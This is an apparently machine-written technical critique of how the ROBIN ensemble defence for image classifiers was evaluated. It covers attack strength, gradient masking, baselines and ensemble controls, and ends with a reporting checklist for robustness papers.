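The two networks presumably come from separate training runs, perhaps with slightly different settings. Balanced ROBIN has 63.6% at a budget of 1.0, which is 0.7 points above the first network and 1.9 above the second. Kanai and colleagues found standard deviations of only 0.2 to 0.3 points between their own runs, so training noise may usually be smaller than these differences. Even so, switching between two nominally identical baselines changes the gain by 1.2 points, more than half of the 1.9-point lead.

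### How much a stronger attack would have to find

More test images and more training runs reduce random error, but they don't correct for adversarial examples that the attack misses. If a stronger attack lowers ROBIN's accuracy by a points and the single network's by b points, the gain shrinks by a − b points. For the l-infinity ResNet-18, the gain disappears once the new failures found on ROBIN outnumber those found on the single network by 120.

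That is small compared with the effect of changing the attack. The six attacks on ROBIN gave results almost ten points apart. Qian and colleagues reported the lowest result from three of them but ran only one attack on the single network, which somewhat favours the single network. Combining their attacks image by image would hardly have changed the result, since in the l-2 test the softmax attack failed on only four of the images where the best arm attack succeeded. But a different kind of attack, such as a targeted margin attack, might succeed on images where both failed.

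In tests of other ensembles, a stronger attack lowered accuracy by widely varying amounts. Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, tested ensembles of eight ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 2 to 8 points lower than under 20-step PGD when the ensembles averaged their members' probabilities, and 4 to 24 points lower when they took the highest probability that any member gave to each class. A 1.2-point lead under PGD is small compared with the variation in these gaps, so it can't establish which of two models is more robust.

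Small gains can also change sign. Deng and Mu propose additional training on adversarial examples made against the whole ensemble. On CIFAR-100, this raised one ensemble's accuracy under PGD from 18.5% to 18.8% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 15.5% to 14.4%. (Their headline improvement of up to 17% is relative. It corresponds to a rise from 39.6% to 46.3% under PGD, or 6.6 percentage points.)

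AutoAttack might also widen ROBIN's lead. In Kanai and colleagues' experiments, switching from 100-step PGD to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 4.5 points for ordinary adversarial training but only 1.5 for the one-versus-rest loss. ROBIN uses the same kind of loss, though in separate networks, so its accuracy could also fall less than the baseline's.

### Warning signs in ROBIN's results

The Carlini-Wagner attack was much weaker than PGD in some of the tests, and not always on the same model:

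| CIFAR-10 model | Single: PGD, 10 steps | Single: Carlini-Wagner | ROBIN: PGD, 10 steps | ROBIN: Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, l-2 | 47.5% | 47.9% | 55.5% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-18, l-infinity | 43.7% | 51.1% | 44.8% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-50, l-infinity | 44.4% | 62.0% | 46.1% | 61.4% |

ROBIN's gain under the Carlini-Wagner attack alone is 17.7 points in the first row and −0.6 in the last. On the small CNN, the attack is about as strong as PGD against the single network but ten points weaker than PGD against ROBIN, which suggests that its settings didn't suit ROBIN's outputs. On ResNet-50, it fails against both. The Carlini-Wagner results therefore reflect how well the attack worked more than how robust either model is, and a comparison should use only the result of the strongest attack on each model.

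ROBIN's lead also depends on the test budget. The ResNet-18 trained at 4/255 leads the single network by 0.5 points at that budget and by 5.5 points at 8/255. Qian and colleagues present this growing lead as a strength, but a slow decline in accuracy can also be a sign of gradient masking. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) plotted accuracy against the budget for models with misleading gradients. Accuracy fell slowly and stayed above zero even when the attacker could change every pixel by its full range. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes a ResNet-20 that kept 16% accuracy under an iterative attack with no effective limit, because of gradient masking with the cross-entropy loss.

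ROBIN shows no masking of that degree. It was trained with an l-2 budget of 0.5, and its accuracy falls to 4.0% under an attack with a budget of 3.0, compared with 1.8% for the single network. An attack with an unlimited budget would be a better check and would take very little compute.

The lead can reverse at small budgets. The balanced l-2 model trained at 1.0 is 1.9 points ahead at that budget but 1.4 points behind at 0.5, and 2.1 points behind on clean images. Raising a single network's training budget similarly increases its accuracy under strong attacks and reduces it under weak ones. ROBIN may therefore be at a different point on the same trade-off, and a comparison at one budget can't show whether it is a real improvement.

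The l-2 budget labels are also inconsistent. Balanced ROBIN scores 63.6% in the main results at a budget of 0.5 against ten PGD steps, but 77.2% in the appendix for nominally the same setting. The appendix lists the 63.6% result, with the same clean accuracy of 86.9%, under a training and test budget of 1.0. In the comparison of attacks, the softmax results at budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 match the appendix results at 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0. One set of labels must be wrong by a factor of two. The gain is about two points in either case, but nobody can compare ROBIN's l-2 results with another paper's without knowing which labels are right.

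### A baseline that someone has tuned

Using the same hyperparameters for both models keeps the comparison simple, but it doesn't show that ROBIN outperforms a single network with settings chosen for that network. Qian and colleagues' tables list two single networks that perform nearly as well as ROBIN.

Under l-2, a single network trained at twice the perturbation budget has about the same robust accuracy as ROBIN's ten networks. Going by the appendix's labels, ROBIN trained and tested at a budget of 0.5 has 77.2% accuracy, and the single network trained and tested at 0.5 has 75.0%. The two single networks trained at 1.0 have 77.9% and 77.1% when tested at 0.5, but their clean accuracy is 1.5 to 2.8 points lower than ROBIN's. Doubling the budget doesn't help under l-infinity, where a network trained at 8/255 has lower accuracy at 4/255 than one trained at 4/255.

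At an l-infinity budget of 8/255, a single ResNet-18 trained with TRADES has 83.3% clean accuracy and 44.7% accuracy against ten-step PGD. ROBIN, which uses ten networks, has 80.5% and 44.8% with plain adversarial training. Changing the loss of a single network therefore achieves nearly the same robust accuracy as switching to ten networks, with higher clean accuracy.

The baseline is also weak compared with other groups' results. Kanai and colleagues' ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training kept 48.0% accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack, 3.6 points more than ROBIN kept under 20-step PGD. They used test-set performance to decide when to stop training, which inflates their result somewhat, and Qian and colleagues may have lowered theirs by training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. A method that improves a weak baseline may not improve a strong one.

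The best single models are much further ahead. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Boytsov and colleagues list the top CIFAR-10 results from around the start of 2024 as 66.6% without additional training data and 71.1% with it, both at 8/255. It would be unfair to expect ROBIN's ResNet-18s to match those models. A convincing test would train both the components and the baseline with a leading model's recipe and check whether the gain remains.

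### Ten networks against one

ROBIN's gain might come from its size, since it has about ten times as many parameters as its baseline. Qian and colleagues reply that their ResNet-50 is about as robust as their ResNet-18, but that doesn't rule out size as the cause.

Going from a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-50 only doubles the model's size, from 11 million to roughly 24 million parameters, by adding depth, while ROBIN makes a ResNet-18 model ten times larger, at 110 million parameters, by adding networks. Size does seem to matter when starting from a smaller model. A single ResNet-18 beats a single small CNN by 13 points under l-infinity and 14 under l-2. ROBIN's largest gain, 8.0 points, is also on the small CNN, where extra capacity should help most. Even with that gain, its ten small networks remain six points below one ResNet-18.

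Combining several networks can help even if none of them is binary. Deng and Mu prove a result of this kind for two networks. They consider *ambiguous pairs* of images, which come from different classes but lie very close together. Adversarial training flattens a network's loss around each image, so the network tends to give both images the same label and get one wrong.

Suppose network A labels both images "cat". It gives cat a probability of 0.7 on the real cat and 0.55 on the dog. Network B labels both "dog", with a probability of 0.7 on the dog and 0.55 on the cat. If these are the only two classes, the average probability of the right answer is

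$$\frac{0.7 + 0.45}{2} = 0.575$$

on each image. The ensemble gets both right, although each network gets only one. If both networks had labelled both images "cat", averaging wouldn't have helped.

Deng and Mu show that the ensemble has a lower expected error on such pairs than one network, whether the ensemble averages the probabilities or takes the highest. They assume that the loss has limited curvature and that each network behaves like A or B at least 42.5% of the time. The theorem covers simple fully connected networks and does not quantify the improvement. It also counts errors on fixed images, not under attacks that adapt to the ensemble. Still, it is a reason to expect ten averaged multiclass networks to do somewhat better than one.

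Their experiments compare ensembles with each other and not with a single ResNet-20, so they don't fill the gap. The best ensemble kept 40.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than Kanai and colleagues' single ResNet-18. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using an ensemble either, because eight ResNet-20s have about a fifth of the parameters of a ResNet-18.

ROBIN should be compared with an ensemble of ten multiclass ResNet-18s, each adversarially trained in the same way and combined by averaging logits. If that ensemble also gained 1.2 points over a single network under l-infinity, none of ROBIN's gain could be credited to the binary tasks. Qian and colleagues had already trained five multiclass networks per architecture to compare gradient directions, but they did not report the networks' robust accuracy as an ensemble, which would have provided half of this control.

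A single wide network with 110 million parameters would be a useful second control, because it would show whether the same capacity works better in one model. If ROBIN beat the wide network but not the ensemble, the benefit would come from combining separately trained networks. If it beat both, the binary tasks would be the likely cause, provided the attacks were equally strong on all three models.

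### Where AutoAttack fails

AutoAttack would be a fairer test of these models than 20-step PGD, but passing it isn't enough to show that a gain is real. Boytsov and colleagues built classifiers that are almost immune to its gradient attacks but easy to fool by other means. They put a small denoising network, the front end, before an existing classifier and trained only the front end, using adversarial training with a tiny learning rate for at most one pass through the data. The front end leaves images nearly unchanged.

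In one case, the classifier behind a front end was adversarially trained with a budget of 2/255 and attacked with a budget of 8/255. Accuracy was 92.4% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks but fell to 41.0% when Square Attack, which needs no gradients, was added. Boytsov and colleagues then combined three such models at random, with a new combination for every query. The randomness made the scores unreliable for Square Attack, and accuracy under AutoAttack's attacks was 90.8%. Because the front ends change images so little, an attacker can compute perturbations on the bare classifiers and use them against the full model, and this simple attack lowered accuracy to 18.2%. With 500 test images, the 99% margins of error are 2.5 and 3.6 points, far smaller than these drops in accuracy.

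This is relevant to ROBIN even though ROBIN isn't random. Qian and colleagues argue that their softmax attack deals with obfuscated gradients because softmax is continuous and differentiable. Boytsov and colleagues' front end is also fully differentiable, and it has a skip connection, which normally helps gradients to flow. But being able to compute a gradient doesn't guarantee that it gives an attack a useful direction.

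A gradient-free attack helps detect this problem because it should normally be weaker than a gradient-based one. Ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18s kept 53% accuracy against a version of PGD that estimated gradients from the model's outputs, and 42% against standard PGD. Qian and colleagues didn't report such a test for ROBIN.

The rule that combines predictions can cause the same failure. Zhang and colleagues found this in the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence, which takes scores from several layers, normalises them by layer and by class, and uses the third-highest score for each class. They lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy in steps:

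| Attack at 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, computed with the combining rule replaced by a plain average | 32.6% |
| With gradients averaged over the defence's randomness | 27.5% |
| With more steps, more averaging and a margin loss | 11.3% |

Replacing the combining rule caused the largest drop of any step. The attacker used the plain average only to find perturbations, then tested them on the original defence. The last result comes from only 100 images, so its margin of error is about six points, but that is small enough to clearly rule out the claimed 62%.

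Zhang and colleagues also used a test that resets the model's final layer and retrains it so that every test image has an adversarial example within the budget. A sound attack should then succeed on every image, but the defence's original attack succeeded on only 60%. This test would let an evaluator check an attack on a combined model without knowing the model's true robust accuracy.

Even an attack written for one type of ensemble can have the wrong objective. Dbouk and Shanbhag, in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, studied ensembles that pick one of two networks at random for each prediction. Such an ensemble was about 15 points more robust than a single adversarially trained network under an adapted PGD attack that follows the gradient of the expected loss, but less robust than that network under their own attack.

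A two-dimensional example shows how the expected loss misleads PGD. Suppose the attacker can change δ₁ and δ₂ within an l-2 budget of 1, and the two networks' scores for the true answer are

$$s_1 = 0.9 - \delta_1, \qquad s_2 = 0.9 - \delta_2$$

A network makes an error when its score is below zero. Using the whole budget on δ₁ gives s₁ = −0.1, so the first network fails and expected accuracy falls to 50%. But the average cross-entropy is highest when the attacker splits the budget equally, which leaves both scores at 0.19 and causes no errors. In a one-versus-rest model, changing two components' scores at once usually works better because both scores count towards the same margin. Whether the attacker should concentrate on one network or split the budget therefore depends on how the model combines the networks.

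### Can language-model agents design the attacks?

Adaptive attacks take expert time, which language-model agents might reduce. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code of 51 published image defences and asked them to produce adversarial images. An attack counted as successful if it brought accuracy below half of the clean accuracy. The best agent, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the defences (21%). An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of 24 defences that a self-study course had rewritten to be easy to analyse, but far fewer of the 51 real ones.

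The best agent got 31 of the 51 defences to run in a standard form and made 22 differentiable. A single gradient step was a useful attack on 13 of those 22, and PGD was useful on 11. When gradients pointed in unhelpful directions, the agent never correctly identified a fix, which is often the hard part of attacking a combined model.

Much more capable models have appeared since these tests, so the 21% is a poor guide to what agents can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised language-model attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, although that doesn't show how well agents would do against image classifiers.

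The benchmark's threshold also makes it unsuitable for judging small gains. ROBIN's l-infinity ResNet-18 has 80.5% clean accuracy, so an attack would have to bring it below 40.3% to count. An attack could wipe out ROBIN's entire lead over the single network and still count as a failure. An agent could help in a more limited way, by trying many losses, step sizes and restarts on both models with the same computing time. Someone would still have to check its attacks, as the re-evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere" shows. One of the defence's designers found that, in the first version of the re-evaluation, each stage of the attack measured the budget from the previous stage's output, which allowed perturbations ten times too large.

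### A short reporting checklist

A report on a new combined model should include the following:

1. The norm, the pixel range and the budgets used in training and testing, with clean accuracy and a curve of robust accuracy that continues until it reaches zero.
2. The number of test images, the two counts of images that only one model gets right, and the mean and spread over at least three training runs of each model.
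3. Results for a well-tuned single network, a single network trained with the same binary loss, and an ensemble of as many multiclass networks as the model has components.
4. For every model, the share of images that survive all attacks, including a targeted margin attack on the combined logits, AutoAttack and a gradient-free attack, with enough steps and restarts that more make no difference.
5. The attack's success rate on planted adversarial examples.
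6. A separate script that loads the saved adversarial images and checks their labels, pixel values and distance from the originals using the unmodified model.
7. Code, trained weights and a list of software versions. Carlini and colleagues started with 211 defence papers that had public code and could reproduce only 46 of them.
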